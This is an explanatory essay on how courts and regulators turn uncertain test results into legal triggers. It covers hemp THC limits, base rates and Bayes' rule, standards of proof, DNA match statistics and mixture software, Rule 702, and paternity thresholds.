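# How Courts and Regulators Turn Probabilistic Technical Evidence into Legal Triggers

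## How a legal rule depends on an uncertain test

Many legal duties, rights and penalties apply only if a technical test gives a certain result, and the test can be wrong. For example, US regulations limit hemp to 0.3% THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. If a crop tests at 0.35%, the laboratory's margin of error determines whether the crop passes or the farmer must treat or destroy it. Courts face the same difficulty with DNA matches and IQ scores, as do regulators with chemical measurements and, more recently, tests of what AI models can do.

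A legal trigger is the condition that makes a duty, right or penalty apply. If the condition depends on a number, that number is the cutoff. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance which facts decide the matter, as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour does. A standard states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves a court or official to judge afterwards whether someone met it. Cutoffs belong to rules, but a judge applying a standard may rely just as heavily on a test.

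### From the underlying concern to the consequence

Legislators wanted to separate an industrial crop from a drug crop. They chose the share of THC in the dried plant as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that distinction and set the cutoff at 0.3%. A laboratory measures the THC, an official compares the result with the cutoff, and a legal consequence follows. Errors can occur at every step, including the choice of proxy.

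The THC limit is an imperfect proxy for the concern about drug use. A crop at 0.31% THC is hardly more of a drug than one at 0.29%, and more accurate laboratory testing cannot change that.

A hemp lot's test result depends partly on which plants the inspector cuts, because nobody tests every plant. CDFA's *Performance Based Sampling* (2023), a briefing from California's agriculture department, describes an early federal rule that required growers' programmes to collect enough samples to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of the plants in a lot exceeded the acceptable THC level. Laboratory error adds further uncertainty, and the result also depends on which compounds the test counts. The federal method adds together THC and THCA, a compound in the plant that can turn into THC.

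A decision rule is the stated method for turning an uncertain reading into "met" or "not met". The July 2026 text of the federal hemp regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, gives an example. A reading of 0.35% with a measurement uncertainty of ±0.06 points produces a range of 0.29% to 0.41%. That range includes the 0.3% limit, so the crop passes. If the uncertainty were ±0.04 points, the range would start at 0.31% and the crop would fail.

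Finally, the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, treats a result above the acceptable level as "conclusive evidence" that the whole lot breaks the rules. The grower must then dispose of the lot or remediate it, and so bears the full effect of any error in the sampling or chemical analysis.

### What a positive result is worth

A false positive is a "yes" result when the truth is "no". A false negative is the reverse. Neither error rate alone gives the chance that a particular positive is correct, because that chance also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people or things tested.

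Suppose a test never misses the condition and wrongly flags 1% of people who don't have it. An agency gives it to 10,000 people, 10 of whom have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10 | about 100 | about 110 |
| Negative | 0 | about 9,890 | about 9,890 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 10 of the 110 positives, about 9%, are true. Reading the 1% error rate as a 1% chance that a given positive is wrong is the prosecutor's fallacy, which has a long history in criminal trials.

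Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that separates the test from the population. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, and the rule runs:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here a person with the condition always tests positive, and a person without it has a 1% chance of testing positive, so the ratio is 100. The prior odds of having the condition are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives 100 to 999, which is again a probability of about 9%, so a person who tests positive still probably doesn't have the condition.

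The same evidence can justify different conclusions, depending on the other evidence in the case. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, gives the example of a defendant with type A blood and a crime scene where type A blood was found. About 42% of people have that type, so the match has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If the other evidence put the probability that the blood was the defendant's at 50%, the match raises it to 70%. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 10, the match raises the probability only to 19%.

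In the worked example, the 1% error rate was given. In practice someone must estimate it from trials, and the estimate has its own random error. Statisticians usually express that error as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value in a stated share of cases, often 95%. Kaye and Stern warn that this does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside the one interval in front of the court, and they list courts that have read it that way, including a federal court in California in 2018.

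In their example, firearms examiners compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and made no mistakes. Examiners with a true error rate of 6.5% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of that result. With 6.5% instead of 1% in the table above, there would be about 650 false positives alongside the 10 true ones. The interval also does not cover systematic error. If mothers of children with birth defects remember taking a drug better than other mothers do, a larger study will narrow the interval without removing the bias.

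### How sure is sure enough

Whether a 9% chance is enough to act on depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the condition is present. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Holding back is a mistake with probability p, and its expected cost is p × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

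If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A positive in the worked example, at 9%, is just below that, so acting on it makes sense only if a miss is at least about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

The threshold can also apply to the likelihood ratio directly. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, describes the likelihood ratio test, which goes back to the statisticians Neyman and Pearson in 1933 and accepts a hypothesis when the ratio exceeds a critical value. Under Bayes' rule, that value is the harm of a false alarm relative to the harm of a miss, divided by the prior odds. If the two harms are equal and the prior odds are 1 to 999, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 999. The same technical test can therefore be strong enough for a suspect whom other evidence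 already implicates but too weak for screening a crowd.

Legal standards of proof are much like these thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives their usual translation into probabilities. "Preponderance of the evidence", the ordinary civil standard, means a probability above 0.5. "Clear and convincing evidence" means perhaps 0.75 to 0.8, and "beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, means 0.9 or 0.95. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives 0.9. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers a ratio of nineteen, which gives 0.95.

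The burden of proof combines the standard of proof with a rule about which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. Both mattered in the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay. The employer had to prove that its sales representatives fell within an exemption, and it lost at trial because it had not done so by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough and sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider the same facts. Consistent with the cost formula, it reasoned that the preponderance standard lets the parties in an ordinary civil case share the risk of error roughly equally. The Court has required a higher standard when the government wants to confine someone to a mental hospital, end a parent's rights or take away citizenship.

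American courts don't instruct juries in numbers, and some have refused to define reasonable doubt at all. Convicting whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 0.9 would not guarantee nine wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction, because the mix of errors depends on the cases that come to court. If the evidence gave each of 100 defendants a 0.95 probability of guilt, a jury applying the threshold would convict them all, about five wrongly, and would acquit no guilty person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes disagreement over how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal, and over whether the standard of proof should rise with the seriousness of the charge.

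### The trouble with bare statistics

A deeper objection is that a high probability may not justify a verdict at all. Laurence Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that mathematical methods at trial would conflict too sharply with other values for courts to use them generally. His blue bus example became the standard puzzle. A bus runs down a colour-blind woman, and there is no other witness. One company, Blue Bus, owns 80% of the buses in town. The probability that it is responsible is 0.8, well over the civil threshold, yet most people are reluctant to make the company pay on that figure alone.

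In the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher thought experiment (1977), a thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid and there are no tickets to check. Each spectator is therefore 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. If a civil claim needs only a probability above 50%, the organisers could sue all thousand spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

The bus case comes from a real one, *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. At about one in the morning, a driver in Winthrop met a bus she described as a "great big, long, wide affair". The trial judge directed a verdict for the bus company without letting the jury decide whose bus it was, and the higher court upheld the verdict.

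Some writers think the intuition is wrong. Shaviro argues that if 80% is the only reasonable estimate, a verdict for the injured woman minimises the risk of injustice, and that the court should direct one. Defenders of this view add that people trust eyewitnesses far more than research on eyewitness error warrants.

Most of the literature tries to justify the intuition against liability in these cases. One proposal is that a plaintiff who offers only a market share has probably not looked very hard for evidence, so the factfinder should lower the probability. This explains the bus case, but in the rodeo case there is no more evidence to find. Another proposal is that liability based on statistics alone would create bad incentives. A company with 80% of the buses would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, including the fifth or so that its rival caused, and a spectator who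 bought a ticket would be no safer from a lawsuit than one who climbed the fence.

The proposal most relevant to tests uses the likelihood ratio. The organisers could present the 499 figure against any spectator, whether or not that spectator had paid, so on this view the ratio is one and the figure has no value as evidence about the individual. Philosophers and lawyers still dispute this. Christian Dahlman has argued that the ratio is well above one on plausible assumptions, and Marcello Di Bello has argued that it is unknown.

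The contrast with a real test seems broadly right to me, whatever the exact value is, because a blood result depends on whose blood it is.

A positive result in the worked example has a likelihood ratio of 100 but leaves the condition only 9% probable. The bus statistic has the opposite problem, since it gives a probability of 80% but perhaps no information about this particular bus. To catch both problems, a rule has to cover both the final probability and the quality of the test.

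### Four places to absorb the uncertainty

Lawmakers can rarely remove the error from a test, but they can choose to account for it in the cutoff, the decision rule, the burden of proof, or the severity and reversibility of the consequence.

Moving a test's cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the effect for lie-detector screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, assuming a more accurate test than the evidence supported. If the cutoff is low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and 1,598 of them are loyal. If it is raised so that only 41 people fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass.

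A decision rule can favor either side without changing the legal cutoff. The hemp regulation gives the grower the benefit of the laboratory's uncertainty. A regulator more concerned about missing violations could instead act on any reading whose uncertainty range reaches the cutoff. Some authorities set a fixed margin, called a guard band, between the legal cutoff and the reading at which they act.

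Lawmakers use the burden of proof to decide which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. They can require the government to prove its case to a high standard, or they can create a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that follows from the test result unless the other side disproves it. The hemp regulation goes further and makes the test result "conclusive evidence", which settles the matter.

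The consequence is the easiest of the four to overlook. A milder or reversible one makes a false alarm less harmful, so a lower probability is enough to justify acting. The National Research Council advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation and never as grounds for personnel action. At the sensitive setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does, so investigating everyone who fails is justified only if missing a spy is more than about 200 times as bad as investigating a loyal employee for nothing. Firing people on the same result would require a far higher ratio.

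## DNA match statistics in criminal trials

When a suspect's DNA profile matches one from a crime scene, the jury needs to know how strong that evidence is. The traditional measure is the random match probability, the chance that a person picked at random from the population, and unrelated to the suspect, would have the same profile. It is often expressed as one in a very large number. American courts encountered a similar calculation in a case about a stolen purse, almost twenty years before DNA typing existed.

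### Collins and the 1 in 12 million

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blond ponytail who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen the driver, and a neighbour's identification of Malcolm was weak. The prosecutor therefore called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, under which the probability that several independent events all occur is the product of their separate probabilities.

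The prosecutor supplied the probabilities himself. Tribe lists them: 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a girl with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for blond hair, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard, and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor told the jury that these estimates were conservative and that the true figure was "something like one in a billion", and the jury convicted.

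In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction. The prosecution had offered no evidence for any of the six probabilities it multiplied together, and its expert, a mathematics instructor, had admitted that he could not put a probability on a yellow car. The prosecution also had not shown that the features were independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches, so multiplying 1/4 for a moustache by 1/10 for a beard makes the combination look rarer than it is. The court added that no calculation could allow for a mistaken witness or a false beard, and that jurors given a number would probably forget those risks.

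Its last objection applies even when every input is correct. The figure measures how rare such couples are, and the jury had to decide which couple committed the robbery. Let Pr be the chance that a random couple fits the description and N the number of couples who could have been there. If at least one couple fits, the probability that another one does too is

[1 − (1 − Pr)^N − N × Pr × (1 − Pr)^(N − 1)] / [1 − (1 − Pr)^N]

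Using the prosecutor's figures, with Pr at 1 in 12 million and N at 12 million, there was about a 42% chance that a second couple in the area matched the description.

Tribe had drafted much of the *Collins* opinion as a law clerk, but did not disclose this until 2004. In his 1971 article he argued that courts should count the risk of misuse against using mathematics, because jurors cannot check the mathematics and tend to be impressed by it. His oldest example is the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, the French officer wrongly convicted of spying. A prosecution witness found four coincidences among 26 letters of a document, but calculated the chance of four coincidences in four attempts, which is hundreds of times smaller than the chance of finding four among the 26.

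### Computing a random match probability

DNA typing fixed several of these faults. Laboratories examine a fixed list of sites on the genome, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Because the list is set in advance, an analyst cannot pick only the sites that happen to match. The versions of a locus are called alleles, and a person inherits one from each parent at each locus. Laboratories estimate how common each allele is by typing samples of people from the main population groups.

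If a person has two different alleles at a site, with frequencies p and q, the expected share of the population with that pair is 2pq, since either parent could have contributed either allele. If both alleles are the same, the share is p². These formulas assume that people choose partners without regard to the alleles in question. The analyst then multiplies across sites, which assumes that the sites are independent. Here is a three-site example with invented frequencies:

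| Site | Allele frequencies | Unrelated person matches | Full sibling matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.30, inherited twice | 0.30² = 0.09 | 0.423 |
| 3 | 0.05 and 0.10 | 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 0.290 |
| All three | | about 1 in 28,000 | about 1 in 24 |

Three sites already give a small match probability, and laboratories use many more. If 1 person in 20 matched at each of ten sites, the combined probability would be about 1 in 10 trillion.

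The sibling column differs so much because siblings have a one-in-four chance of inheriting the same two alleles, and a one-in-two chance of sharing one. A sibling therefore matches at each site at least a quarter of the time, however rare the alleles are, so a random match probability has little bearing on a defence that blames the defendant's brother.

### The ceiling principle

Population structure causes a milder version of the same problem. In 1991, geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl argued in *Science* that labels such as "Caucasian" or "Hispanic" cover many subgroups whose members tend to marry one another and whose allele frequencies differ. If the true culprit belongs to the suspect's subgroup, the frequencies for the broader group can make a match look much rarer than it is. Ranajit Chakraborty and Kenneth Kidd replied in the same issue that the effect was small in practice.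 Some courts, including a California appeal court in *People v. Barney* (1992), excluded the statistics because they took the dispute as proof that scientists had not accepted the calculation.

In 1992 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, proposed a compromise called the ceiling principle. Geneticists would sample 100 people from each of 15 to 20 populations and, for each allele, use the highest frequency found in any of them or 5%, whichever was higher. Until those samples existed, laboratories were to use a cautious upper estimate from existing databases, with a minimum of 10%. In the example above, the 10% minimum alone would double the figure for site 3 and change the result from 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 14,000.

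Like a guard band, the ceiling moved the match probability in the defendant's favour. Population geneticists attacked it because no one had derived the margin from the actual size of the problem. The ceiling used each allele's highest frequency across groups, and the resulting set of frequencies describes a population that does not exist. Supporters could reply that a court needs a safe number rather than an exact one, and that even the inflated figures were usually small enough to support a conviction.

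A second committee dropped the principle in 1996. By then geneticists had much more data on how far subgroups differ, so the committee could correct for the difference directly. Its correction uses a quantity called θ (theta), which measures how much more likely two members of a subgroup are to share an allele than the broader frequencies would imply. The committee suggested 0.01 for most of the US population and 0.03 for small isolated groups. When the suspect and the possible culprit come from the same subgroup, the match probability for two different alleles becomes

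2 × [θ + (1 − θ)p] × [θ + (1 − θ)q] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)]

Setting θ to 0.03 and using the corresponding formula for identical alleles changes the match probability in the three-site example from 1 in 28,000 to about 1 in 8,600. The committee also judged that figures from adequate databases would usually be within a factor of ten of the true value. With modern profiles, an error of that size does not change the practical conclusion, since a jury has little reason to treat 1 in 10 trillion differently from 1 in 1 trillion.

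### The prosecutor's fallacy

Better frequency estimates did not stop lawyers and witnesses from misreading them. In 1994 a Nevada jury convicted Troy Brown of raping a nine-year-old girl. The state's expert put the random match probability at 1 in 3 million. Asked whether the likelihood that the DNA was not Brown's would be .000033, she agreed that this was "not inaccurate". The prosecutor told jurors they could be "99.999967 percent sure".

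In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court defined the prosecutor's fallacy as treating the random match probability as the probability that someone else was the source of the DNA. The Court said it is also a mistake to treat the probability that the defendant was the source as the probability of guilt, since a person's DNA can be at a crime scene for innocent reasons.

The error can be large. Suppose 100,000 other men could have left the sample and no other evidence distinguished them from Brown. At 1 in 3 million, the expected number of matching men among them is about 0.03, so there would be roughly a 3% chance that one of them was the source. That is about 100,000 times the prosecutor's figure. Other evidence against Brown would reduce the 3%, but the DNA match alone would not justify a lower figure.

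Brown also had four brothers, two of them living nearby. The expert put the chance of one brother matching another at 1 in 6,500. Laurence Mueller, a biologist whose report Brown's lawyers relied on, put the chance at 1 in 263 for a single brother and 1 in 132 for at least one of two. If the jury had thought Brown and the two nearby brothers equally likely before hearing the DNA evidence, Mueller's figures would leave about a 0.75% chance that one of those two brothers was the source.

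The Supreme Court nonetheless reversed a ruling that had set the conviction aside. The match was still powerful evidence, the brothers had been sober and gone to bed early, and a rational jury could have convicted. The Court did not decide whether the fallacy had made Brown's trial unfair, because he had raised that claim too late.

English judges dealt with the prosecutor's fallacy by limiting what experts may say. In *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal gave the example of a profile found in one person in a million. About 26 men in the United Kingdom would share it, so if nothing else were known about the defendant, the chance that he was the criminal would be 1 in 26. The expert may give the frequency and estimate how many people share the profile, but may not give an opinion on how likely it is that the defendant left the stain. The judge then tells the jury that the defendant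 belongs to a small group of possible sources and that they must decide from the other evidence whether he left it.

Describing a DNA match statistic to jurors as a small group of matching men works well when the figure is one in a million. With a modern figure of one in a billion, the expected number of matching men in the United Kingdom is a small fraction of one, so the description no longer helps jurors.

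*R v Adams*, decided the same year, concerned a different defendant, Denis Adams. The prosecution's DNA evidence implicated him with a match probability of 1 in 200 million, but almost all the other evidence favoured him. The victim had failed to pick him out, she thought her attacker was much younger, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The defence wanted jurors to weigh all the evidence together, so the statistician Peter Donnelly showed them how to do so with Bayes' rule.

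Donnelly's illustrative calculation began with odds of about 1 in 200,000, before any evidence, that a local man such as Adams was the attacker. The failed identification cuts those odds by a factor of nine and the alibi by a factor of two, which leaves about 1 in 3.6 million. A DNA match probability of 1 in 200 million then raises the odds to about 55 to 1 for guilt. The defence disputed the DNA figure, and if the match probability is 1 in 2 million, the odds are nearly 2 to 1 for innocence.

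The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the trial judge had not properly guided jurors who did not want to use the method. It also objected to the method itself, saying it led jurors into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". At the retrial the jury got a questionnaire for the calculation and convicted again. The Court of Appeal dismissed a second appeal and ruled firmly against such evidence in ordinary cases. Its reasons are understandable, since two jurors could assign very different numbers to the same alibi. But the ruling disadvantages defendants like Adams, who must answer in words even when the prosecution presents its strongest evidence as a number in the hundreds of millions.

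### Laboratory error

A random match probability covers only coincidence. It leaves out the chance that someone swapped two tubes, contaminated a sample or misread a result. If the suspect is not the source, a reported match can come about in either way, so its probability is approximately

random match probability + laboratory false positive rate

Suppose the probability of a coincidental match is 1 in a billion and the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons. Someone who is not the source then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reported as a match, so the likelihood ratio of the reported match is about 10,000 instead of a billion. If the other evidence leaves 10,000 equally likely sources besides the defendant, the probability that he is the source is about 50%. Testing more sites until the probability of coincidence falls to 1 in a trillion would leave that figure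 at about 50%, because the laboratory's error rate would be unchanged.

In 2011 British police charged Adam Scott with a rape in Manchester after a private laboratory reported his DNA in the victim's sample. The laboratory had reused a plastic tray that still held traces of his DNA from an unrelated incident. Scott spent months in custody before the error was discovered.

The two National Research Council committees disagreed about what to tell juries. The 1992 committee wanted laboratories to measure their error rates in blind proficiency tests and disclose them. The 1996 committee opposed including an error rate in the match probability, because an average over many laboratories and years may not apply to the case being tried. It preferred splitting samples so that a second laboratory could repeat the test. Retesting is the better remedy where enough DNA remains, since it can reveal a mistake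 in that case. Where the sample is used up, the error rate is the only safeguard left, and a jury that hears only a match probability of "one in a billion" has not been told about it.

### Mixtures and likelihood ratios

The calculations so far assume a clean sample from one person. A gun that several people have handled may carry skin cells from all of them. At each site the laboratory sees a chart of peaks, one for each allele, whose height reflects the amount of DNA. Three alleles could mean that one person contributed two and a second person contributed the third, or that three people contributed one each. An allele from someone who left little DNA may not appear, which analysts call dropout, and the copying process creates small false peaks known as stutter. Examiners used to sort the peaks by eye, and studies found that knowing about the case could sway them, often against the suspect.

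Probabilistic genotyping software replaces much of that judgement. The analyst enters the peaks and an estimate of how many people contributed. The program then proposes a possible set of profiles and the share of DNA from each person, predicts the peaks they would produce, and compares the prediction with the chart. After repeating this many thousands of times, it gives each possible genotype a weight according to how well it accounts for the peaks. It uses the suspect's profile only at the end, to calculate a likelihood ratio comparing the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture with the hypothesis that an unknown person did.

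Here is a simplified version for one site and one contributor, again with invented numbers:

| Possible genotype | Weight | Share of population with it | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

If the suspect has genotype A, the peaks have a weight of 0.7 under the first hypothesis and an average weight of 0.063 under the second, so the ratio is 0.7/0.063, or about 11. The ratio is about 1.6 for a suspect with genotype C and zero for one whose genotype the program has ruled out. If the peaks had allowed only genotype A, the ratio would be 1/0.05, or 20, which is the inverse of the random match probability.

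The program multiplies the ratios across sites. Ten sites like this one would give a suspect with genotype A a ratio of about 29 billion, compared with 10 trillion for a clean sample and about 100 for a suspect with genotype C. Modest changes in the weights therefore change the final number hugely. The weights depend on the program's model of dropout and stutter and on the analyst's count of contributors.

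The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, points out that the ratio is not a probability of innocence or guilt. Reading it as one commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

### Rule 702, Daubert and the scientists' test

Before an American jury hears any such ratio, a judge decides whether the method behind it is good enough. The older test, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), requires that the relevant scientists generally accept the method, and some states still use it. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gave judges factors to consider: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer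 reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control it, and whether it is generally accepted.

The list sets no maximum error rate, and a method may pass although one factor counts against it.

In its 2016 report on forensic science, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) called for forensic methods to meet two standards. Foundational validity means that studies on samples with known answers show how often a method gets the answer wrong. Validity as applied means that the examiner could carry out the method reliably and did so. PCAST said that without an estimate of the error rate, a statement that two samples match is scientifically meaningless, and that experience and professional practice cannot replace measurement.

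PCAST accepted DNA analysis of single-source samples and simple two-person mixtures. It rejected a common older statistic for complex mixtures, which examiners calculated after making subjective choices about the peaks. It judged genotyping software promising but found enough evidence to support it only for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and the total amount was sufficient. Outside that range it wanted more studies, preferably by people who had not developed the software.

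### Gissantaner and 7% of a mixture

*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeal from Michigan decided by the Sixth Circuit, concerned a sample far outside that range. Police found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate, and the government charged Gissantaner, a convicted felon, with possessing it. STRmix, a program developed by a New Zealand government institute, divided the DNA on the gun among three people in shares of 68%, 25% and 7%. Gissantaner matched the 7% contributor, whose DNA came from about eight or nine cells. STRmix calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million for the match.

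The trial judge held a hearing and appointed two experts, who disagreed about whether STRmix was reliable for this sample. She excluded the evidence, mainly because the state laboratory had not properly checked the program on such small contributions of DNA.

The appeals court reversed. It held that anonymous peer review was enough and that the trial judge was wrong to require testing independent of the developers. It noted that more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had dealt with STRmix, at least two of them by outsiders. The laboratory had tested mixtures in which a contributor supplied as little as about 3% of the DNA, and a study of 31 laboratories and the FBI's own checks also covered small shares. The court left any remaining doubts to cross-examination. It quoted PCAST's description of such software as "a major improvement over purely subjective interpretation" but did not discuss PCAST's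 20% limit. The newer studies address much of PCAST's concern about missing evidence, but less of its concern about who had produced the evidence.

On error rates, the court relied on a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix wrongly favoured inclusion about 1% of the time, mostly with low likelihood ratios. That rate covers any ratio above one, so it understates the strength of a ratio of 49 million. If the program's model is correct, a non-contributor has, by definition of the ratio, at most a 1 in 49 million chance of scoring 49 million or more. But a study of 300,000 people is too small to confirm a rate that low, and a high ratio does not reduce the chance that a tube was swapped.

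The court recognized that the match statistic did not by itself prove that Gissantaner had possessed the gun. His cells might have reached it through a handshake with his roommate, and the government still had to prove possession beyond a reasonable doubt.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, its review of the field, in draft in 2021 and in final form in December 2024. The draft drew 63 sets of comments totaling almost 450 pages, according to NIST. Before the final version appeared, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, relied on the draft in *United States v. Russell* (2024). The trial judge had admitted evidence from the DNA software STRmix without a *Daubert* hearing. The appeals court held that this error was not harmless, partly because the draft had found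 no accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA.

In *United States v. Anderson* (March 2026), the Third Circuit compared the two versions of the NIST report. NIST had deleted the passage about criteria but kept its finding that too little public data existed for an outside assessment of the software. The court responded that *Daubert* had never made outside review decisive.

In a Pennsylvania case, police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identity card. The state laboratory could not say whether the DNA mixture on the gun matched him. Cybergenetics' program TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion, and five other programs gave similar ratios. Agreement among programs is better evidence than a single program's result, but programs can also disagree. Before Oral Hillary's 2016 murder trial in New York, TrueAllele found a sample inconclusive while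 STRmix favoured a match. The judge excluded the STRmix result.

The government's expert, the founder of Cybergenetics, cited a study with a false positive rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, and estimated the rate at Anderson's ratio as about 1 in 146 trillion. No laboratory could run enough comparisons to observe the second rate, so it must come from the model whose reliability was in dispute. Anderson's lawyers asked for the program's source code, citing an average of six errors per thousand lines of software. The court refused because the lawyers already had the algorithm, a log of bug fixes and an opportunity to run the program on about 27,000 other profiles, and had not tied any actual error to the result. The developer had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies, and the court left that issue for cross-examination.

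The Third Circuit's ruling shows how much still goes to the jury more than two years after a change to Rule 702. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight for the jury. The Third Circuit applied the new standard of proof, but to the question of whether the method was "reliable enough", and a method can be reliable enough even when the expert's conclusion is wrong.

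Rule 702 also leaves a gap when no expert testifies, as when a technician reads out a program's answer without knowing how the program works. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's requirements to such "machine-generated" evidence. Commenters found the term too broad and disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the proposal. Its redraft covers only artificial intelligence, ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and requires notice to the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The gap does not affect the DNA programs in *Gissantaner* and *Anderson*, because experts presented their results.

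Courts have declined to set a cutoff, such as a minimum likelihood ratio for conviction. The English Court of Appeal also set none in *R v Tsekiri* (2017), where it held that a DNA match on an object at the scene can be enough for a case to go to the jury without other evidence, depending on the circumstances. The judge decides whether the method is valid, and if there is a trial, the jury weighs the match statistic with the other evidence. The Third Circuit left Anderson's objections to cross-examination, but no jury heard that cross-examination because he had pleaded guilty after the judge admitted the evidence, keeping only his right to appeal.

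## DNA results that trigger a legal presumption or a police step

Legislators have set probabilities at which DNA evidence creates a presumption of paternity, though criminal courts have declined to set one at which it proves a case. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirement of statutorily prescribed procedures to improve effectiveness of child support enforcement*, states that receive federal child-support funding must presume that a man is a child's father once genetic tests show a "threshold probability" that he is. Each state picks the probability and decides whether the man may rebut the presumption. New York chose 95% in 1994. The Uniform Parentage Act, a model law that state legislatures can adopt, uses 99%.

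### The 99% and 100-to-1 rule

Under the 2002 version of the Uniform Parentage Act, a man is "rebuttably identified" as the father if tests show at least a 99% probability of paternity, calculated with a prior probability of 0.50, and a combined paternity index of at least 100 to 1. The Texas Family Code's *Genetic Testing Results; Rebuttal* uses this wording. The 2017 version keeps the same numbers but refers to a "genetic parent" and a "combined relationship index". The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Report of genetic testing* and the California code, as FindLaw reproduces it, follow the 2017 text. The 2017 drafters noted that a genetic parent is not automatically the legal parent. If someone else already has a claim to the child, the court may have to decide based on the child's best interests.

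The paternity index is a likelihood ratio. At each site the laboratory works out which allele the child must have received from the father, then divides the chance that the tested man would pass on that allele by the allele's frequency in the population. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Plemel v. Walter* (1987), which involved blood groups, the child had inherited a B gene from the father. Brent Walter had one A gene and one B gene, so he would pass on the B half the time, and about 6.58% of such genes in the population were B. His index for that system was 0.5/0.0658, or 7.6. Multiplying the indexes for all 19 systems tested gave 178.

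To turn the index into a probability, the laboratory combines it with a prior by Bayes' rule, written here in probabilities instead of odds:

probability of paternity = (index × prior) / (index × prior + 1 − prior)

The table applies the formula to an index at the legal minimum and to the indexes from two Kentucky criminal cases, decided in 2002 and 2016.

| Prior | Index 100 | Index 388 | Index 11.9 million |
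|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 97.7% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 79.7% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 9.1% | 28.0% | 99.99% |

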